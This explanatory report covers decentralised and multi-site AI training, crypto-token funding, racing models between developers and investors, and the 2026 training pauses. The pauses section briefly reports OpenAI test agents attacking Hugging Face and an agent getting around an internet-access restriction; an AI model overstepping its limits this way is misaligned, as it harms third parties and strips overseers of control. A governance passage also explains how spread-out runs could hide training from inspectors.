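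Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and a blockchain network scored the contributions and paid for them in crypto tokens. At least 70 participants took part at some point. Lidin and colleagues compare the finished model with two models of similar size trained in data centers, the LLM360 project's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B.

| Test | What it asks for | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
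|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest end of a passage | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what a pronoun means | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
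| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B beats LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests with a little over half the training compute. But Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and developers have since learned to select much better training text. Covenant used a newer collection of web pages, so the comparison reflects three years of progress in data as well as the effect of pooling. Lidin and colleagues suggest that differences in data explain why their model did worse on some tests, and they could also explain why it did better on others. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the result as a standard model for 2023 or 2024 that is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

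The run was cheap by the industry's standards. At the average participation, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days. On average, 24 machines were active and 17 had their work accepted, so at $50 an hour per machine, the chips would have cost between $1.6 million and $2.4 million. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5 in 2024 cost about $480 million.

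The Pluralis-8B run, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, is a better test of how much the internet itself reduces performance. Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model in a data center with the same data and compression. The pooled model had slightly higher error than the reference, and it recovered even after many contributors left at once. However, the reference run covered fewer than half of the steps, and because both models used compression, the comparison does not measure how much compression harmed them. Per unit of rated computing power, the pool processed 63% as much text as an ordinary H100 cluster.

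The pool's chips together had the rated computing power of only about 40 H100s, and Pluralis supplied at least 30% of that from its own machines. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak could do the run's computing in about 13 minutes. Pluralis kept the pool small by admitting no more than about 60 contributors at a time, so only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join ever got in. Adding copies of a section of the model raises the risk that they drift apart.

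Orion-100B has the most parameters of the four, but it was only a demonstration. Macrocosmos rented the 48 chips itself, in five American data centers, and stopped training after about two days to save money. Cruz reports that training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on machines in one place, not counting the time for combining the copies. At 9,000 tokens a second, training Orion-100B on as much text as Covenant-72B would have taken almost four years.

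No larger pooled run appears to have finished since July 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B planned a model more than ten times as large, after a dispute over how the network was run, but no result has followed. Groups that can get chips in one place tend to use them. Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-3, its next large project, on a central cluster. The open research project Marin began a 535-billion-parameter run in the late summer with chips donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of those parameters for each token and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five times the compute of the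 largest pooled run.

### How far the pools can grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than those for the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, or mid-2031.

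The growth seems to have stalled since then. Epoch AI placed the largest pooled runs of 2025 between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B falls within the 2025 range. This is only one year of data from a handful of projects, so a single large run could restore the trend.

Bandwidth probably won't stop pooled training runs from growing. INTELLECT-1 reduced its data transfer using only long rounds and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections, and a run with 64 times the compute. Sending some parameters while the chips work on others could increase the compute by another factor of four. Together these steps would take a pooled run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has yet combined all the methods at that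 scale, and some may not work well together.

A bigger pool also wastes more of its compute. In experiments with DiLoCo, going from one node to eight had the same effect on the model as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a pool of 10,000 nodes needs about six times the compute of a single cluster to reach the same result. Frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so a factor of six equals about 13 months of growth. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and newer methods may waste less.

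The harder problem is finding enough machines. Epoch AI looked at two existing networks that have no central owner. One of them, Folding@home, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. Over 100 days, that speed would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. It equals the rated speed of only about 2,400 H100s, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that speeds measured on protein simulations do not carry over directly to AI.

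Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will contribute to a network that pays them. Its miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Those machines cannot train AI, but the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more compute than was used to train any model Epoch AI knew of in 2025. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it would pass that level a little over a year after Grok 4.

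From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute. At 20-fold growth a year, they would reach even the upper limit in less than three years, but catching up with the frontier would take five. Epoch AI thinks the growth could last three to six years, which is possible only if it slows. It does not expect pooled runs to reach the frontier this decade.

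The world has a lot of other AI hardware, and some of it must sit idle at times. But owners of modern chips can rent them to developers, and rents rose in 2026. A pool has to match those rents while getting less training out of each chip. The leading companies have no reason to contribute, since they can afford data centers that do the work more efficiently.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks, is better suited to pooled computers than initial training is, because distant machines can attempt the tasks with a copy of the model that is a few updates old and send back only the finished text. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way, and the machines attempting tasks used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though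 the cause is unclear. A frontier company could outsource the same work, but it would have to send its most valuable model to strangers' machines.

Internet pools hardly affect when somebody first builds advanced AI at present. If a leading developer added all of Covenant-72B's compute to its own training run, the run would grow by about 0.1%, equivalent to about five hours of progress. Pools matter more for how soon others can follow, since models trained this way are usually published. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run with a thousandth of a leading run's compute is more than four years behind, although better algorithms and data make up part of that gap. Kryś and colleagues see one possible advantage over frontier developers, which is that people who would not hand over private data, such as recordings from their cars, might let a model train on it if the data never left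 their own machines.

### Linking a company's own data centers

Large companies already own enough chips, but they use similar methods because no single site has enough power for all of them. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when one company controls all the sites, and reserving "decentralised" for pools with many contributors.

Google has tested a version in which sites do not wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In simulations with eight data centers, the links needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. When the simulated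 hardware failed often, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the ordinary method.

Google's method also lets a company mix old and new chips in one training run. Mixed chips were one of SpaceX's problems at Colossus 1. With a method like this, an owner might keep a mixed cluster for its own training instead of renting it to a competitor.

A company that can lay its own cables may not need to reduce the traffic between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training. The sites would exchange full updates after every step, as in ordinary training, over a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic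 cable.

The plan works because a larger run can use larger batches. Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens and take almost five seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and with enough cable the sites could finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. Even if the chips stood idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

Epoch AI estimates that the cables and switches would cost $410 million. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the 10 gigawatts of data centers would cost $380 billion, so the network would add about 0.1% to the cost.

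Power is easier to find in small amounts. American requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts have taken more than 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one giant customer that might go bankrupt. But a company with 23 sites needs many more permits, and a failure at any site or cable can disrupt the training run. Future training methods might also require faster links than a long-distance network can provide. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, and to link sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

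Linking sites is useful only for the largest training runs. A company can answer users and run most experiments at separate sites without linking them, and this work takes up most of its compute. Suppose a developer's largest run would always be half as large without links, while its experiments continued as before. If each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the developer would be about three months behind. Linking sites would avoid nearly all of that delay, even if the linked run took five days longer. The benefit grows if single sites stop getting bigger, because the largest run one site can handle then falls further behind the developer's plans each year.

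Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI development much. The study shows that the network is affordable and fast enough, but the 23 sites are only an illustration, and the plants' owners may be unwilling to sell that much power. The company training the model would still have to buy the chips and construct the buildings. Linking sites can prevent a delay later in the decade, when the largest training runs may not fit at any one site, but it has little effect on when earlier milestones arrive.

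### What governments can still see

Many plans for regulating AI assume that training a powerful model requires a large data center, which a government can find and inspect. European law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. A pool as large as Folding@home could pass the threshold in about 50 days without any single site looking unusual.

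Today's pools are easier to stop than their supporters suggest. Pluralis runs a server that decides who may join, and it kept the first and last sections of the model on its own machines. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage at the American company Cloudflare and used chips of a kind normally found in data centers. A government with power over Pluralis could have interrupted its run, and one with power over Cloudflare could have interrupted Covenant's. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training system in July 2025, but several projects aim to build one. Such a system would have no company in charge, so officials trying to stop it would have to find the participants one by one.

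A developer could use the same methods to hide a training run from inspectors. It could rent a modest cluster from each of several cloud companies, train a copy of the model on each, and rarely exchange updates between them. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged data only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the intervals longer or irregular. No single cloud company would see a run above the legal threshold. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to detect this, and that current work on such checks is too slow.

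A large company's linked sites pose less of a problem for regulators. A data center of several hundred megawatts needs permits, a grid connection and thousands of chips, and its owner is known. But a rule that applies only to buildings above a certain size could miss a training run spread over many smaller ones, so regulators would have to count all the sites used to train one model.

Controls on chip exports should remain effective, because low-communication training reduces the traffic between chips but not the number of chips a model needs. However, it weakens controls on the fast equipment that links separate clusters. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules also cover the connections inside each machine and the speed of its memory, which a pool cannot replace with an internet connection.

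## Paying for AI development with crypto tokens

People who used their machines to train Covenant-72B over the internet received crypto tokens in return. A token is a digital unit that people can own and trade. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records who owns each token. Creating tokens costs almost nothing, so a group without revenue, lenders or a cloud partner can still offer them in exchange for compute.

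Some projects hold an initial coin offering (ICO), selling tokens to the public before they have built anything, and spend the proceeds on staff and chips. Others keep issuing new tokens to people who supply computers, which takes no cash at first. But the suppliers have to pay for electricity and rent in ordinary money, so they sell many of their tokens. The arrangement lasts only while other people want to buy the tokens, either to use the network or because they expect the price to rise.

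### OpenAI's plan to sell a coin

In January 2018, OpenAI, then still a charity, considered raising $10 billion through a coin offering. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had estimated that developing AGI would cost that much. Buyers might have received a claim on future computer time. An email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* calls the plan an "instrument to purchase compute in advance".

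OpenAI and Musk disagree about whether he ever supported the offering. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says he agreed to it in mid-January, knowing it would involve a for-profit subsidiary, and told the others that they had solved their long-term funding problem. Musk testified in 2026 that he had opposed the idea, according to AIChief's *The ICO OpenAI Almost Had*, which cites The Verge. He also told the jury that most cryptocurrencies "are scams", according to Kubinec's *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin* (2026).

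The emails are consistent with a change of mind about the coin. On January 21, Altman warned Musk that OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about its possible unintended effects, and proposed consulting the whole staff. Musk answered "Absolutely", so he knew of the plan and did not object to it that day, though he may not have endorsed it. On January 31 he wrote that he had considered the offering and would not support it, because OpenAI and everyone involved would lose their credibility. In the exchange, which OpenAI (2024) published, Brockman replied that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking", so Musk's refusal was probably not the only reason the plan ended. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge later dismissed Musk's lawsuit after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, but the suit concerned OpenAI's turn to profit rather than the coin.

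Dropping the coin probably did not slow OpenAI's research in 2018. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Microsoft first invested well within that time.

The offering would also probably have raised much less than $10 billion. The largest ever completed, for the EOS blockchain, raised about $4 billion over the year to June 2018. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion in early 2018, but American regulators sued, and in 2020 it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion. Many buyers in those years paid in ether, a cryptocurrency that lost about 90% of its value between January and December 2018. If OpenAI had kept its proceeds in ether, they could have lost most of their value before it was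 ready to spend them.

### An AI project that did sell tokens

SingularityNET, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sold $36 million of tokens in about a minute in December 2017. It used the money to build an online marketplace where developers sell AI services, such as image recognition, for tokens. The marketplace opened in early 2019.

SingularityNET's token sale raised about a quarter of what donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit. That was enough to hire programmers and build a marketplace, but not to buy a computing cluster big enough to train frontier models, and SingularityNET has not produced a model that competes with the leading developers' models. Other coin offerings went worse, and Kubinec notes that people mostly remember the period for projects that collapsed soon after raising money.

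### How Bittensor pays its contributors

Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, pays contributors continuously instead of raising a lump sum. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes a marketplace in which participants earn a token called TAO for contributing AI models and evaluating those of others. The study put the market value of all TAO at about $2.12 billion, the most of any decentralised AI project at the time. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation, not money the network can spend. Each day, the network can pay out only the value of its new tokens, about 3,600 TAO since the rate halved in December 2025.

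Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to one task, and Covenant-72B was trained on Subnet 3. Each subnet has its own token, which contributors can exchange for TAO. Validators, who must deposit tokens, score the contributors, and the blockchain combines these scores to determine how much each contributor is paid.

Someone has to check that these scores reflect useful work. In Bittensor's original design, participants rated one another's models. *PoGO* (2025), a proposal for a rival system, points out that dishonest participants could coordinate to raise one another's ratings. *Bittensor Protocol* analyses nearly two years of data from Bittensor's subnets and recommends tying rewards more closely to performance.

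### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Subnet 3 uses a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and the run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round, a validator scored a few participants' changes to the model, in these steps:

1. It measures the model's error on a random sample of text, applies a small part of one participant's changes to a copy, and measures the error again. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the participant scores 0.004. Harmful changes score below zero.
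2. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that participant. Someone who trained on the assigned text should improve the model more there than on random text. Someone who copied another participant's changes has no such advantage, and over many rounds this part of the score stays close to zero.
3. It ranks the participants it tested in that round and updates their long-term ratings, much as chess players' ratings change after a tournament. Ranks are more reliable than raw scores, because the same participant's raw score can vary greatly from one round to the next.
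4. It multiplies the long-term rating by the result of the copying check to get a final score.

The validator could test only five participants a round in this way, because each test required running the model several times. It quickly checked whether many more had submitted on time, in the right format and with an up-to-date copy of the model. Each failure cut the copying part of the score by a quarter, so five failures in a row removed about three quarters of it.

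Pay is proportional to the square of the gap between a participant's final score and the lowest score in the group, so a participant with twice the gap earns four times as much. This encourages someone with ten chips to combine them into one strong contribution instead of registering ten weak ones.

Gauntlet works without identifying the participants or their hardware. It can still miss a harmful contribution, or detect one only after it has caused damage. To limit that damage, the system rescales contributions so that no single one can dominate the average. The validator with the largest deposit chose which 15 participants' changes went into the model each round, so one party had a good deal of control over a network that anyone could join.

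### What a fall in the token's price does

A contributor's average pay follows from a simple formula:

pay per chip-hour = tokens issued × token price ÷ chip-hours supplied

Suppose a network issues its suppliers 1,000 tokens a day for 100,000 chip-hours, and each token sells for $300. The suppliers earn $3 per chip-hour. If the token's price falls by 20%, they earn $2.40. A supplier whose chips cost $2.70 an hour to run or rent goes from a profit of 30 cents an hour to a loss of 30 cents.

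| | Before the fall | Just after | After some suppliers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token price | $300 | $240 | $240 |
| Paid out each day | $300,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Chip-hours supplied each day | 100,000 | 100,000 | 88,900 |
| Pay per chip-hour | $3.00 | $2.40 | $2.70 |
| Profit for a supplier with costs of $2.70 | $0.30 | −$0.30 | None |
| Profit for a supplier with costs of $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.70 |

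As suppliers leave, the remaining ones share the same number of tokens and earn more. In this example, the departures stop when the network has lost about 11% of its compute. If all suppliers had been breaking even at $3, the network would have lost 20%. Some suppliers may stay at a loss because they expect the price to recover, but those who rent their chips by the hour can leave immediately.

The formula also makes growth difficult. If the network attracts twice as many chips at the same token price, the pay per chip halves. Leading developers have expanded their training compute fivefold a year. To grow that fast, a network with fixed issuance would need its token's price to rise about 3.4-fold a year, even with compute per dollar improving at its usual rate. Bittensor's schedule halves its issuance from time to time, so its token's price would have to rise faster.

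Unlike a company, which can sign a contract for more machines, a network that relies on tokens can get them only if the pay attracts enough suppliers. Participation in training Covenant-72B was lower than planned, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule to process the intended amount of text.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no single owner. Dare and Steeves had co-authored the Gauntlet paper less than a year earlier.

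Three people jointly approve upgrades to Bittensor's software. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre" because he believed Steeves controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. Dare accused Steeves of stopping the issue of tokens to Covenant's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own community channels, and timing large token sales to put pressure on it.

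Steeves did not address these accusations in his first public replies. He wrote that the affair would lead to subnets that run without a leader, and announced a rule that would tie control of a subnet to how long its owners commit to locking up their tokens. Investors would then see well in advance that an owner was preparing to sell. Some users criticised Covenant instead, for leaving without warning its supporters.

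TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, a drop of almost 16%. By late that evening it had recovered to $294, 13% below its starting price. In the example above, even that smaller fall would reduce pay from $3 to $2.61 per chip-hour, less than a supplier's costs of $2.70. Contributors to Covenant's own subnets probably lost more, since the value of those subnets' tokens depended directly on the company that had just left.

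The dispute came after Covenant-72B had finished training, so it did not interrupt that run, but it shows how quickly this kind of funding can change. A lender under contract cannot normally withdraw over a quarrel with the borrower. If Dare's account is right, one person stopped a project's income without involving a court or a creditor. Even if the account is wrong, one company's announcement cut the value of everyone's pay within hours, including that of suppliers working on unrelated tasks.

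### Selling access to a model that no contributor can copy

A token would have steadier demand if customers paid to use the model the network had trained. Covenant AI published its model for anyone to use for free, so its contributors cannot expect much income from it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) argues that contributors will not pay for training that costs hundreds of millions of dollars unless they can recover the money. It proposes that no one should be able to obtain the complete model, so that customers must pay the network for access and contributors can share the revenue.

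Pluralis's method splits the model between machines, as in the Pluralis-8B run. Splitting the model does not by itself keep it secret, because a participant could copy every section by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. The network therefore keeps changing the sections so that copies made at different times do not fit together.

Suppose the network multiplies everything that section A sends out by 4, and makes section B divide what it receives by 4. The model's answers stay the same. Later the network adds a further factor of 3 in the same way, so section B now divides by 12. A thief who copied section A before the second change and section B after it gets a third of the correct value. The real system does this with large random matrices instead of single numbers:

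(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

V holds the last set of parameters in one section, and U holds the first set in the next. T is a random matrix, and its inverse, T⁻¹, cancels it. The machines discard T after each change, so a thief would have to guess T or retrain the mismatched sections to work together.

Long and colleagues tested the method on two existing models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. When the models used high-precision numbers, they predicted text almost exactly as well after 10,000 changes as before. With a change every 30 seconds, the models took 3% longer to answer users and used 10% more memory, while training took 1.6% longer. A thief who tried to repair mismatched sections needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch.

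These models are small, and 10,000 changes at one every 30 seconds take only about three and a half days. At that rate, a run as long as Covenant-72B's would need more than 200,000 changes. The method also assumes that no attacker controls a large share of the machines. It does not stop a customer from training a competing model on the model's answers. A thief who saves 40% of the cost of a very expensive model also still gains a lot. The experiments tested whether the model stays secret and keeps working, but not whether customers would pay enough to support its contributors.

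### How much compute the tokens buy

Bittensor issues 3,600 new tokens a day, worth about $386 million a year at $294 each. If the network spent all of that renting H100s at $3 an hour, it could run about 14,700 of them all year. That is less than 1% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and adding it would have put OpenAI about two days ahead.

Even this overstates what tokens contribute to training, because validators, token holders and subnet owners take a large part of the new tokens, and many subnets work on other tasks. The chips used for Covenant-72B would have cost only about $2 million to rent. Most were a kind developers were already competing for, so the tokens probably moved compute from other users more than they added to the world's supply.

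Tokens have not added enough compute to change when a leading developer reaches a new capability. Anthropic spends roughly $10 billion a quarter on compute. For Bittensor to pay suppliers that much in newly issued tokens, its token, TAO, would have to trade at about $30,000, a hundred times its price in April 2026, even if every new token went to suppliers. Cryptocurrency has probably helped frontier developers more through Bitcoin, whose miners built the large power connections that some of Anthropic's data centers now use.

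## Coordination problems among funders and developers

A developer that thinks AI is advancing too fast can slow down, but its rivals may then overtake it. An investor with the same worry can refuse to buy a developer's shares, but somebody else will probably buy them. So developers and investors could all prefer a slower pace and still build and fund AI as fast as they can.

### Two developers and one prize

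Suppose two equally able developers are racing to build the same powerful system, and each can be careful or hurry. If only one hurries, it wins; otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's system has a 90% chance of working if the winner was careful and a 60% chance if it hurried. If the system fails, there is a disaster and both get nothing. If it works, the winner gains 100 and the loser 20, because everyone benefits a little from working AI. If both are careful, each can therefore expect to gain 0.9 × (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 54.

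| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 54, B gets 54 | A gets 12, B gets 60 |
| A hurries | A gets 60, B gets 12 | A gets 36, B gets 36 |

A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry. Each then expects 36 instead of the 54 it would expect if neither hurried, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 40%.

Suppose a disaster also lowers each developer's payoff by 50. If its rival is careful, a developer now gets 40 from hurrying and 49 from being careful, so two careful developers have no reason to switch. But if B hurries, the chance of disaster is 40% whatever A does, so the extra loss doesn't affect A's choice, and A still does better by hurrying. Each developer will therefore be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful too.

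*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that covers both cases, which are named "Preemption" and "Trust". In a third case, "Subversion", the leader stops and the laggard speeds up to catch up. Which case applies depends partly on the gap between leader and laggard, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control.

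Other models differ on how much fear of disaster restrains a race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a careless developer bears the risk itself, which gives it a reason to take care. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe hits everyone and that the winner gains a sizeable advantage. Under these assumptions, the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because a player that waits comes second.

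### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of this kind, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

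A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. If e = 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

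s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
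| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger here. More information also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team cuts back on safety to stay ahead when it knows a rival is close behind, but without that information it has no particular rival to fear.

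Adding teams to the race usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. If capabilities range up to 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

This model does not include spending. Chance determines capability, so investors cannot increase it, and the model has no dates, so it cannot show whether money makes the winning AI arrive sooner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all competitors equally.

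Adding funders to the model implies that backing the leader is safer than paying for a new challenger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's AI has a 40% chance of working. An investor who raises the runner-up's capability by 0.2 cuts that chance to 20%, while one who gives the same help to the leader raises it to 60%. But more money for the leader probably also means that powerful AI arrives sooner.

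### Is the money replaceable?

Investors also have an incentive to race. They earn the most by backing the winner and can lose no more than they invest, while a disaster would hurt everyone. Suppose a fund is offered $100 million of a $10 billion share sale and expects to make $30 million on it. If the fund declines, other investors fill 95% of the gap. The developer raises $5 million less, or 0.05% of the sale, and the fund gives up its expected profit with almost no effect on the pace of AI.

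Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regards advanced AI as a threat to humanity, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said his aim in investing was to "displace money that doesn’t care". He has also argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, that his wealth pays for work on AI safety, and that this work is needed most in scenarios where AI advances fastest.

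If other investors would have fully replaced Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, his money didn't speed up AI, but it also gave him little power over the company. To steer Anthropic, he had to offer something other investors would not, such as patience or a say over who sat on the board. He took no board seat himself and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher. An investor shut out of Anthropic by Tallinn's investment could also have put the same sum into a competitor.

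Tallinn had doubts when he invested. He told Semafor that backing a safety-focused company was good but also "proliferation", since one more developer could speed up the race. Adding a team carries the same danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. By 2023, Tallinn thought his plan had failed, and he wanted governments to cap the compute used to train new models.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favour once he owned part of it. These reasons hold even if other investors would fully replace his money, because nobody else can supply a particular person's approval. Tallinn accepts that well-regarded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

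A developer can most easily replace an investor's money when many investors want the same shares and each holds a small part, as in Anthropic's heavily oversubscribed public offering. This is hardest for a developer that has only donations and nothing to sell, like OpenAI before Microsoft invested. Anthropic's first round falls between the two, because its founders had already built leading models at OpenAI and would probably have found the money elsewhere, perhaps a few months later.

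Investors who are willing to wait for returns can make a difference even when others could have supplied the same amount of money. Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. An investor who needed quick revenue might have pushed for an earlier release, and rivals would have hurried to respond.

The replacement argument also weakens as more people act on it. If a hundred funds each took 1% of that $10 billion sale, each could correctly say that its own refusal would change nothing, even though the sale might not happen if all of them refused.

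### Bills that fall due during a pause

Anthropic has committed to spending $69.8 billion over the coming year, or about $5.8 billion a month, which is slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It owes nearly all of the committed money whether or not it trains a new model.

Pausing a training run can bring in money for a while, because Anthropic can use the chips to serve waiting customers. If it had moved a tenth of its research and internal compute to these customers in the first half of 2026, and they had paid half as much per dollar of compute as existing ones, it would have earned about $2 billion more in those six months.

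A developer that pauses training starts to lose revenue when rivals release better models and customers move to them. Its fixed payments stay the same, and missed revenue targets can raise the interest on its convertible notes. Fixed payments therefore discourage a long pause far more than a short one. They also make it more expensive to withdraw a model from customers than to stop training its successor, though withdrawal may be more urgent if the model is already dangerous.

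### The pauses of 2026 and what followed

Developers with very high costs paused some of their work in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

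OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after lifting the hold. Later that month, one of the company's agents got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October.

All of these pauses followed security failures, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. They are good evidence that fixed payments don't prevent a short pause, but little evidence of whether a developer could afford to stop for a year.

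Anthropic's next pause, unlike the one before it, was not caused by an incident. On November 30 the company announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to security and safety work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

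On average, about $8 billion of Anthropic's bills fall due every six weeks. Investors did not seem to mind the delay to its next frontier model. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the company's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay harmless, or expected the regulation Anthropic proposed the same day to hurt its rivals more.

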